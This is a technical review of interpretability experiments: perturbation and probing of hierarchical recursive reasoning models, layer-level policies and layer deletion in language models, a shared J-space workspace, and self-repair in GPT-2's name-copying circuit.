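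Zeroing and patching give different results because they test different things. Zeroing tests whether the network can work without a state's contents. It can when z_L is zeroed in one round, because it recovers most paths almost immediately. Patching tests whether wrong contents can cause errors, and a z_L from another maze evidently can. The network soon corrects a wrong z_H, however, so in the middle of the run z_H seems to depend on z_L for the path.

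Zeroing probably also overstates the importance of z_H. In round 15, replacing z_H with one from the wrong maze lowered the score by 26 points, while replacing it with zeros lowered the score by 38.5. The z_H from the wrong maze contains no more information about the correct path than the zeros do, but the network could have produced it. At least some of the damage from zeroing therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar input, though how much is uncertain because the test sets differed.

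Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_L carries the path during the run and z_H matters mainly at the output. This is the best reading of their results, but the rate of valid paths is an imprecise measure because it falls whether the network draws the donor's path or a garbled mixture of two paths. Counting how many cells of the donor's path appear in the answer would show more directly what z_L carries.

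In round 4, replacing z_H with a donor state lowered the Sudoku score by 60.6 points, while replacing z_L lowered it by 2.3. In mazes, the drops were 0.8 points for z_H and 43.2 for z_L. Each task had its own network, and the two networks shared a design but were trained separately. The results therefore show that being the slow state does not determine what a state does, but they do not establish a double dissociation within one network, where one state handles Sudoku and the other handles mazes.

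The difference in roles may come from the random starting weights rather than the type of puzzle, since there was only one network for each task. An experimenter could check this by training several networks on each kind of puzzle and repeating the patching. A direct test of the planner and the worker would also need different scores. For mazes, one score could measure whether the path takes the right corridors, and another whether it has gaps or crosses walls.

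### Readable information and used information

Perturbing a whole state shows that its contents matter but not which ones, so Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to read properties of the puzzle from each state. In the last round of Sudoku, a probe could tell whether a cell's digit was repeated in its row, column or box with 87% to 88% accuracy. The accuracy was nearly the same for z_H and z_L, although patching had shown that the two states affect the answer very differently. Across the three tasks, properties of the solution typically became readable with around 90% accuracy.

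Some of these accuracies are less impressive compared with guessing. The probe on z_H judged whether a Sudoku cell was correct with 82.5% accuracy, but about 82% of the network's cells are correct, so always answering "correct" would do almost as well unless the test examples were balanced. The probes for whether a maze path was valid scored 95.7% on z_H and 92.1% on z_L, while about 93% of paths are valid. The probe directions for violations of the row, column and box rules were nearly identical, so the probes may have found a general sign of error rather than three separate rules.

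To test whether the network uses what the probes read, Rodrigues and Kang removed the probe's direction from the state:

z ← z − (z · w)w

where w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. After this step the probe can no longer read anything, because the state has no component along w. The network's answers barely changed in Sudoku or in mazes, and removing random directions had about the same effect.

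This shows that the probe's direction is not special to the network, but the network may still respond to rule violations. The state has 512 dimensions for each cell, and the same property may be readable along many of them. Probes trained from different random seeds often found different directions, and for several maze properties, probes with accuracies of 78% to 85% pointed in almost unrelated directions. If the network can also read a property along several directions, removing one leaves the others available.

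The result also doesn't hold for every network. *H-Probes* (2026) removed from language models a subspace that probes had used to read distances in a hierarchy. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing a random subspace of the same dimension did. Results on another benchmark were mixed.

Rodrigues and Kang next used sparse autoencoders, which can capture more of a state than a few probe directions. They rewrote the state as 2,048 features, set the 50 most strongly active to zero, converted the features back into a state and continued running the network from there. As a control, they did the same with 50 random features.

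| Network | Top 50 features removed | 50 random features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, cell accuracy | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |

These are changes in percentage points, and none of the differences between top and random features is statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang take this as evidence that the computation is spread across the state instead of depending on a small set of important features.

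Rodrigues and Kang also checked whether HRM's training method was responsible. HRM is normally trained with a shortcut that sends errors back only through the last update of each state in a round. They trained one new Sudoku network with this shortcut and another with full backpropagation, which sends errors back through all the updates in the round. With the shortcut, removing the top 50 features lowered performance by 1.59 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 1.37. With full backpropagation, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points. The top features were again no more important than random ones.

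The close match between 29.64 and 29.63 may come from errors in converting the state into features and back. Rodrigues and Kang measured the losses against the network running without any intervention, so the losses include these errors. If the errors caused most of the damage, it would hardly matter which features the experimenter removed.

The features' low activity makes it more likely that converting the state into features and back caused damage by itself. In the Sudoku autoencoder that Rodrigues and Kang examined, 704 of the 2,048 features were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. If the random features were drawn from the whole set, about 44 of every 50 were almost never active, so removing them should have changed very little. Yet removing random features did as much damage as removing the 50 most active. Running the conversion without removing any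 features would measure the damage from conversion alone.

There was one exception, in Sudoku with sets of 16 features. Removing the top features caused a drop of 3.08 points, compared with 2.13 for random ones, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared with sets of 32, 50 and 64. Rodrigues and Kang also acknowledge that ranking features by how strongly they are active may miss the ones that influence the answer most. Their experiments are good evidence that these methods failed to find a small causal part inside either state, but weaker evidence that no such part exists.

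### How far a disturbance spreads

A planner should presumably work on the whole puzzle and a worker on small areas of it. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) tested this by adding random noise to a state at one cell and measuring how far the disturbance spread. They studied HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a later, smaller network that also has a slow and a fast state but updates both with the same weights.

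Let A(u, v) be the size of the change at cell u after the experimenter adds noise at cell v. The locality of the disturbance is

L(v) = Σ A(u, v) over cells u near v / Σ A(u, v) over all cells u

A value of 1 means the disturbance stays entirely in the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is everything within one step along the path in a maze, the same 3-by-3 box in Sudoku, and the same coloured object in ARC-AGI. Miyanishi and Morimura compared each value with the one expected if the disturbance spread evenly, because a larger neighbourhood contains more of the disturbance by chance.

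Disturbances in z_H stayed at least as local as those in z_L in all six combinations of network and task. If the slow state were the global one, they would be expected to spread further. The difference was largest for TRM in mazes, where locality was 0.580 for z_H and 0.032 for z_L, with 0.026 expected by chance. In Sudoku, locality was 0.193 for z_H and 0.154 for z_L in TRM, and almost equal in HRM, at 0.374 and 0.371.

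The slow state can still spread information over time. When Miyanishi and Morimura followed a disturbance in TRM's z_H into the next cycle, the disturbance's locality in mazes fell from 0.580 to 0.039, close to chance. They therefore describe "local" and "global" as properties of a particular interaction at a particular time, not of a state.

Their measurements do not all agree. When they used derivatives instead of noise to calculate how the states respond to infinitely small changes, HRM's fast state was the more local one in both mazes and Sudoku, as the original account would predict. The two measures differ in what they count as local as well as in the size of the change, since the derivatives measure how much of the total influence on a cell comes from that cell itself. Some of the locality in the noise test may also come from the disturbed cell, which counts as part of its own neighbourhood.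 In Sudoku, an effect on a cell in the same row but a different box counts as distant, although the rules connect the two cells directly.

These results are strong evidence against calling z_H global merely because it is slow. They are weaker evidence against planning, since a network could store a long route by recording information separately at each cell along it. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) still presents TRM's slow state as designed for global structure and its fast state for local details, the reverse of the noise test's result for TRM in mazes.

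### Training without the hierarchy

Other researchers removed the hierarchy before training and compared the resulting networks. The best-known example is *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark. ARC Prize first tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it solved 32% in ARC-AGI-1, compared with the 41% claimed for the public tasks, and 2% in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

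The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. With only one round, the two performed equally well. HRM used more computation for the same number of parameters, which may explain part of its small advantage.

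The number of rounds mattered much more. Networks trained with up to two rounds scored 13 points higher than networks trained with one, and eight rounds roughly doubled the one-round score. Most of the benefit seems to come during training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time still scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the upper module and doubled the lower one from four layers to eight. This version has a single state, which it updates at every step. It performed as well as the original or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

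Rodrigues and Kang's comparison on Sudoku supports the same conclusion. Their best network with a single recurrent state solved 51.4% of 500 puzzles completely, slightly more than HRM. A similar transformer that made only one pass never solved more than 0.4%. Solving the puzzles therefore required repeated passes but not two levels. The slight lead over HRM means little, because they reported the best of several training checkpoints for the single-state network, which solved only 32.6% one epoch later. They used the published HRM without retraining it.

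TRM keeps the two states but not the separate modules. In Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), one small network f makes both updates:

z ← f(x + y + z), repeated n times

y ← f(y + z)

Here y corresponds to HRM's slow state and z to its fast state. Only the network's inputs distinguish the two updates, since one includes the puzzle x and the other does not. The two states can therefore have different roles even though neither has its own weights.

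| Network | Parameters | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |
| TRM | 5 million | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for the two updates | 10 million | 82.4% |
| TRM with a one-step gradient | 5 million | 56.5% |

Giving each state its own network made TRM slightly worse. Training TRM with a one-step gradient, like HRM's, removed nearly all its advantage over HRM. This suggests that HRM's weakness in Sudoku had more to do with its one-step gradient than with how its levels were arranged. TRM also did better than HRM on ARC-AGI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a 7-million-parameter version scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

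The same technical report describes y as the current answer and z as a latent state used to improve it. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) similarly calls them a solution stream and a reasoning stream, while *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) keeps the terms high-level and low-level for the two updates. Describing the two states as an answer and a workspace fits the results of perturbing HRM on Sudoku better than describing them as a planner and a worker. It fits the maze results less well, because there the supposed workspace seems to carry the path for most of the run.

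Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, say it is still debated whether explicit hierarchical modules are needed. Their network, also with 5 million parameters, solved 93.7% of the hard Sudoku puzzles. They trained it to settle into a stable state, so it too shows that performance can improve a lot without more distinct levels.

### Why retraining and perturbation can disagree

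Patching z_H ruins HRM's Sudoku answers, yet a network without a separate z_H can solve about as many puzzles. Both results can be true because perturbing a part tests whether a particular trained network depends on it, not whether training can produce an equally good network without it. Retraining without the part tests the latter.

When a network is retrained without a module, its weights change, and the remaining parts may learn to do what the module did. Retraining is therefore a good way to decide whether to include a module in a design, but a poor way to find out what the module does in an existing network. It is also hard to compare the two networks fairly, because removing a module can change the amount of computation and how errors propagate back to the weights.

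The results for refinement rounds on ARC-AGI disagree in the opposite direction. Cutting the number of rounds at test time had a fairly modest effect on a network trained with up to 16, but training with only one round did much more harm. Perturbing only the finished network would have underestimated the effect of the rounds, because they had already improved its weights during training.

Equal scores also don't rule out levels in the network without the hierarchy. Its single state has 512 numbers per cell, which is enough room for both an answer and a workspace, and training may have separated the two. The researchers who trained these single-state networks compared their scores but did not report perturbing parts of the state to look for such a division.

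## Language models: layers and shared representations as separate levels

HRM's designers gave it two levels before training. An ordinary language model has dozens of layers with no assigned roles, but they all add to the same residual stream. An experimenter can therefore work out which token the model would choose if it ended at any given layer. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose treating each of these choices as a policy, so that one language model contains many internal policies. They train one of these policies separately from the rest.

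### Reading a policy from every layer

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position on its own. If H₀ is the vector for the input token, and Aᵢ and Fᵢ are the outputs of the two blocks in layer i, the state after layer l is

Hₗ = H₀ + (A₁ + F₁) + … + (Aₗ + Fₗ)

At the top of the model, an output matrix E turns the normalised final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues apply the same matrix lower down:

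internal layer policy = softmax(Hₗ Eᵀ)

internal modular policies = softmax(Aₗ Eᵀ) and softmax(Fₗ Eᵀ)

The layer policy reflects everything the model has computed up to layer l, while a modular policy reflects the output of one block.

This is close to the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, except that the logit lens normalises the state first. Tan and colleagues leave out this step because it made the patterns less stable and harder to interpret. As a result, even the internal policy of the last layer isn't quite the policy the model follows.

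The entropy of each distribution, −Σ p log p, is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The reported values are averages over the tokens that models generated while solving maths problems. In every model plotted, entropy was high in the early layers and near zero at the final layer. It stayed high until about the last three layers in Llama models but fell gradually in Qwen models. The feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, fell into three stages according to whether entropy was higher or lower at a block's output than at its input.

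| Layers of Qwen3-4B | Entropy change in feed-forward blocks | Interpretation by Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Positive | Exploration |
| 7 to 26 | About zero | Integration of stored knowledge |
| 27 to 36 | Negative | Convergence on a prediction |

In Llama, the change was slightly positive almost everywhere and convergence came only in the final layer. Further training barely altered the patterns, so they seem to depend on a model's architecture and pretraining.

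The measurement doesn't fully support the names for the stages. High entropy at layer 2 could mean that the model has many candidate tokens, or that the output matrix can't yet decode that layer's vectors. Vector length also affects entropy. Without normalisation, a longer vector with the same direction gives more extreme scores and lower entropy, and vectors in the residual stream typically grow with depth. The change across a block has a similar problem, because the block's input is normalised and its output is not.

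### Rewarding layer 6

The training experiment perturbs one level by changing weights. The whole model generates the answers, and ordinary GRPO raises the probability that the final layer assigns to the tokens of successful answers. Tan and colleagues instead raise the probability of those tokens in the distribution read at layer 6. This updates only layers 1 to 6 and the output matrix, leaving the weights of layers 7 to 36 unchanged. However, the final layer uses the same output matrix, so the perturbation isn't confined to the lower level.

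During this training, the state at layer 6 became more similar to the states near the top of the model. At first, its distribution also stayed close to those of later layers. With longer training, the distributions diverged and the whole model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, increased.

The later layers were unchanged and had been trained to use the output of a layer 6 that prepared information for them, but layer 6 was now increasingly trained to predict the next token itself. This mismatch probably made the model deteriorate. The damage could also compound, because the deteriorating model generates the answers used for further training.

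Bottom-up Policy Optimization starts with a short phase of this training, then runs ordinary GRPO on the whole model. The scores below are averages over four maths benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, which scored 47.44 before either phase.

| Training steps on layer 6 before GRPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.08 |
| 30 | 58.51 |
| 50 | 42.11 |
| 70 | 9.89 |

After 50 steps on layer 6, the final model was worse than the untrained one, even though GRPO then updated every layer. When Tan and colleagues kept this first phase short, the gains held up across three random seeds. The average improvement over GRPO was 3.77 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.53 for Qwen3-8B, and 1.95 and 3.62 for two Llama-based models.

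It is less clear that the improvement comes from a policy at layer 6. In Qwen3-4B, starting with layer 26 gave 57.98 and starting with layer 35 gave 58.34, both almost as high as layer 6. Ordinary GRPO with a learning rate ten times lower above layer 6 gave 58.12 without using an internal policy. Results from other models support the proposal better. In Qwen3-8B, starting with layer 6 gave 66.36, while starting with layer 21 gave only 53.56. In the smaller Llama-based model, the lower learning rate did slightly worse than plain GRPO. But all these scores measure success at reasoning, so the experiment can't show that layer 6 controls one behaviour and the later layers another.

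### Why a readable distribution is not yet a policy

A policy chooses the next action, and a language model chooses its next token only from the final distribution. The experimenter computes the distribution at layer 6, while layer 7 receives the state H₆, which contains much more than a preference for certain tokens. Every later layer depends on H₆, so changing the "policy" of layer 6 changes the input to all of them.

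Kobayashi and colleagues had found that the layer where a subgoal is easiest to read isn't necessarily the best place to change it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in two models fine-tuned on a language of nested brackets, the transformer Pythia and the recurrent model Mamba. At each layer, the experimenters removed the direction that a linear probe used. In both models, this did the most damage at a layer before the last block. The probe was most accurate at the last block, but removing its direction there had almost no effect. As in HRM, though, the information may have remained in other directions.

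### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Deleting a layer tests more directly whether the model depends on it. The residual stream makes this easy, because the experimenter can omit the layer's contribution and pass the state on unchanged. In an early experiment in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. They proposed four stages of processing: combining pieces of words, building features, forming predictions and sharpening the final distribution.

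More recent models are less uniform. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, which also has 36, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Garcia numbers the layers from zero.

| Layers removed from Qwen3-8B | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 17 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 6.6% |
| 32 | 11.2% |
| 6 | 73.9% |
| 17, 18 and 19 | 11.2% |
| 15, 17, 18, 19 and 20 | 45.4% |

A model can therefore work almost as well without one middle layer, but not without several. Later layers may compensate for one missing layer, as backup heads do in a well-known language circuit, or the remaining layers may tolerate small disturbances better than large ones.

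The result of swapping layers depends on the type of swap. Garcia either copied one layer's weights over another's, which removes one of the two computations, or exchanged the two layers, which keeps both but reverses their order. Either test can be used to find pairs of layers that seem alike and choose which layers to remove. In Qwen3-8B, removing three layers chosen by exchange raised perplexity by 10.2%, while removing three chosen by copying raised it by 48.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B the two methods were about equal, at 40.3% and 39.1%. Two layers can therefore work in either order even when neither can replace the other.

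Layer 6, which had a large effect, is where the middle stage begins in the scheme of Tan and colleagues (it is the seventh layer, counting from one). They found the stages in Qwen3-4B but chose the same boundary for Qwen3-8B. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found similar borders by skipping or repeating every block of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B. On part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, accuracy collapsed when a block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Another border lay near layer 25, and skipping layers after it did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy.

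These borders are better evidence for stages than entropy alone, because they come from changes in what the model does. But skipping the last stage is harmless only on that test, since Garcia's removal of layers 28, 31 and 32 raised perplexity by 48.1%. A multiple-choice answer is correct if the right letter gets the highest probability, whereas perplexity depends on the whole distribution, so the final layers may matter mainly for adjusting probabilities. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, where skipping a layer had much less effect on later computation and on the output than in the first half.

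The layers where damage does the most harm can also differ between tasks. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports results for Falcon-H1, which combines attention with state-space blocks. Removing the state-space blocks from the first third of the layers lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 56.8% to 25.5%, about the score expected from random guessing among four options. Removing them from the last third lowered it only to 53.8%. Removing attention from the middle third lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 40% to zero. Solving a maths problem requires a long chain of correct tokens, so a general disturbance may cause wrong answers there even when it leaves multiple-choice answers unchanged.

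The size of a deletion effect is also ambiguous. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, bypassed one layer at a time while keeping the preceding text fixed, so that an altered token could not change later inputs. At the end of the training they examined, bypassing a layer changed the most likely next token in an average of 13.11% of cases in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and 26.65% in the 1-billion-parameter version.

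Tao and colleagues also followed six training runs of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Between an early and a late checkpoint, the share of changed tokens rose from 28.99% to 36.91%, while the contribution removed by the bypass grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the residual state. When they rescaled the disturbances to equal relative size, the later layers' response fell slightly. A layer can therefore become more important because it adds more to the residual state, without the rest of the model becoming more sensitive to it.

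### A shared workspace across layers

Deleting a whole layer tends to affect many behaviours at once, because each layer contains many kinds of information. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues instead perturb a small part of the residual stream across many layers. They compare it to the workspace in a theory of the human mind, which holds a limited amount of information that specialised processes share and that a person can report and reason with.

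To find it, they replaced the logit lens with a Jacobian lens. A small change to the state hₗ at layer l changes the final state at the same position and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these responses over positions and 1,000 texts to obtain a matrix Jₗ, then read the layer as

softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

where W is the output matrix. If Jₗ left its input unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The averaging gives every token a vector at each layer, which points in the direction that makes the model more inclined to say that token now or later. About 25 of these vectors are active at a time, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this component the J-space.

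Using their lens, Gurnee and colleagues found lasting concepts between about 38% and 92% of the way up Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last layers mostly represented the next token, and the results for the first third were nearly unreadable. Layer 6 of Qwen3-4B is only 17% of the way up. If Qwen resembles Claude, that layer held hardly any readable choice of token until Tan and colleagues trained one into it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their lens may miss information in early layers.

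In their main intervention, they measure how much of each of two concepts' vectors an activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that, like this one, have an unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5.

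Some effect on the answer was expected, because the vectors were chosen for their influence on words. In a more informative test, the experimenters identified intermediate concepts with separate probes and split each probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the experimenters held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore passed through the J-space in later layers.

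### What failed and what survived

The experiment that comes closest to an effect table used eight passages, each in an obvious language that was never named. Gurnee and colleagues swapped that language for another in the J-space while the model read the question.

| Task on a Spanish passage | Answer without intervention | Answer after swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
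| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect a switch of language | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" could be read from the J-space about equally well in all four tasks, but only the first two depended on that copy. A model can therefore represent information without using that particular copy for the task at hand. However, the swap didn't change the passage, so the model could still get the language directly from the Spanish words when continuing it.

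A second experiment intervened at every position. The model was given text with lines of a fixed width and either continued it, reported the number of characters in a line or gave the first letter of that number. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed both answers, but the model still broke lines in the right place when continuing the text. The J-space contained no counts during that task, so the model must have represented the width elsewhere.

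Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space vectors at each position, sparing those for tokens that the intact model was about to output. They did this over three ranges of layers. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy to close to zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar and finding answers in a text was almost unaffected.

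Many of the tasks the model could still do after ablation require it to choose or copy an answer, while most of those it failed require it to compose something, which may be more fragile. GSM8K allows a closer comparison because the problems are the same whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. Ablation hurt the model much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately, which is expected if written steps can replace intermediate results in the J-space.

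The evidence separates a shared component from some of the processing around it, but it doesn't show that this processing is divided into modules, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that it does. A double dissociation would also require a perturbation that damages fluent reading and writing but leaves flexible reasoning intact. That may be impossible to demonstrate with text, because if a model can't parse a question, there is no way to test whether it could have reasoned about it.

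The two kinds of task also don't correspond neatly to reasoning and everything else. Anthropic's summary of the work lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. Yet performance on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, fell below Haiku's level, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions was preserved.

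## A language circuit whose parts replace each other

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and is tiny by current standards. They perturbed parts of it that were each much smaller than a layer. The task became a standard test case, partly because removing the parts that seemed to produce the answer hurt the model's performance surprisingly little.

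### How the model finds "Mary"

Each attention block in a transformer has several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the residual stream. Some of the head's parameters determine these weights, and others determine what it copies from the tokens. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

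In the example, "Mary" is the correct answer and "John" is the obvious wrong one. Wang and colleagues scored the model by

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

The intact model averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. It preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but the right name's probability averaged only 49% because other words were also possible. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task. A stricter definition of a correct answer could explain the gap.

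To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". This preserves the fact that there is a name at a certain position, but removes which name it is and whether it has appeared before. They then used path patching to work backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that affected the answer directly, then for the heads that affected those. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes.

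| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record which token came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
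| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy names mainly when the name movers are missing |

Together, these heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. If this account is right, repeating "Mary" should make the model wrongly favor "John" more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This supports their account without relying on ablation.

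The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name's position and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues could reverse either signal separately by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences.

| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Reversed name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The entries are logit differences, so a negative value means the model prefers "John". If P and N are 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, the results roughly follow 2.31P + 0.99N. The two effects are nearly additive, so changing one signal does not greatly alter the effect of the other, even though the same heads carry both.

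### Removing the heads that copy the name

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. The name movers write the answer directly into the residual stream near the end of the model, so removing them should have eliminated much of the difference.

They repeated the path patching with the name movers still missing. Several heads that had contributed little before now contributed the most, and they named the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class "backup name movers". Normally, four of these resemble the name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two respond mainly to "John". The negative name movers now opposed the right answer less, and one supported it.

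An invented example with simpler numbers shows how this misleads an experimenter. Suppose the name movers contribute 3.0 to a logit difference of 3.5, and later heads contribute the remaining 0.5. Removing the name movers has a direct effect of −3.0. But the later heads now add 2.5 more, so the logit difference falls only from 3.5 to 3.0, and the total effect is −0.5.

| Invented example: removed heads | Remaining logit difference | Loss |
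|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0 |
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Later heads | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 3.5 |

An effect table with one row per class would show a small effect for both classes, because either one is enough on its own. Adding a row for the pair, or measuring direct effects, would show that the effect of each class depends on the other.

Removing every possible combination of heads is impractical even in this small model, so Wang and colleagues compared the circuit, with every head outside it ablated, to the whole model. The circuit alone retained 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the whole model about as well, so a close match did not rule out missing backup heads. They therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and checked whether the two scores still agreed. The scores agreed when they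 removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the scores up to 3.09 apart, so the model must have other ways of doing the task that the 26 heads do not include.

### How general and how reliable is the repair?

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups in GPT-2 small came from dropout, which switches off random units during training and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. Dropout may have strengthened those backups, but it isn't necessary for this kind of compensation, because McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

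McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers while the model recalled facts, using 1,209 prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution while most others barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect. The feed-forward blocks near the end of the model, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that token was missing. In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

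Only the Hydra effect involves one part taking over some of another's work. In the feed-forward blocks, a part that counteracted the ablated layer's output has less to counteract once that layer is removed. Both mechanisms reduce the total effect of an ablation, so a small total effect alone cannot show that the model has a backup.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They measured

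self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In the invented example, this is −0.5 − (−3.0) = 2.5. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers of all these models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated and gave the correct token a higher score than before. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect barely predicted the damage from removing them.

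Because of this variation, multiplying each entry in an effect table by a fixed factor cannot correct the table. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and incomplete repair will seldom hide them. A threshold is more likely to misclassify components of middling importance.

### Repair without a repairer

Some of the compensation involves no other head or neuron. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head that agreed with the rest of the model makes the stream shorter, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less. If s is the divisor before ablation and s′ the divisor afterwards, Rushing and Nanda give the change for a head with nothing after it as

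change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

In an invented example, the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and s/s′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The model seems to have recovered nearly 40% of the head's contribution, but only because it scaled up everything else by 2%. In the tested models, this rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication.

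The amount of rescaling depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the smallest Pythia model they tested, the divisor shrank on every selected token when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with outputs from other text. They recommend not setting outputs to zero, or holding the divisor fixed, to reduce this side effect on the measurements.

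They traced another part of the repair to neurons in the feed-forward blocks that normally counteract a head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but they differ between prompts. In one case, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens studied. A set of repair neurons found on one kind of sentence may therefore not be a module that the model uses on other text.

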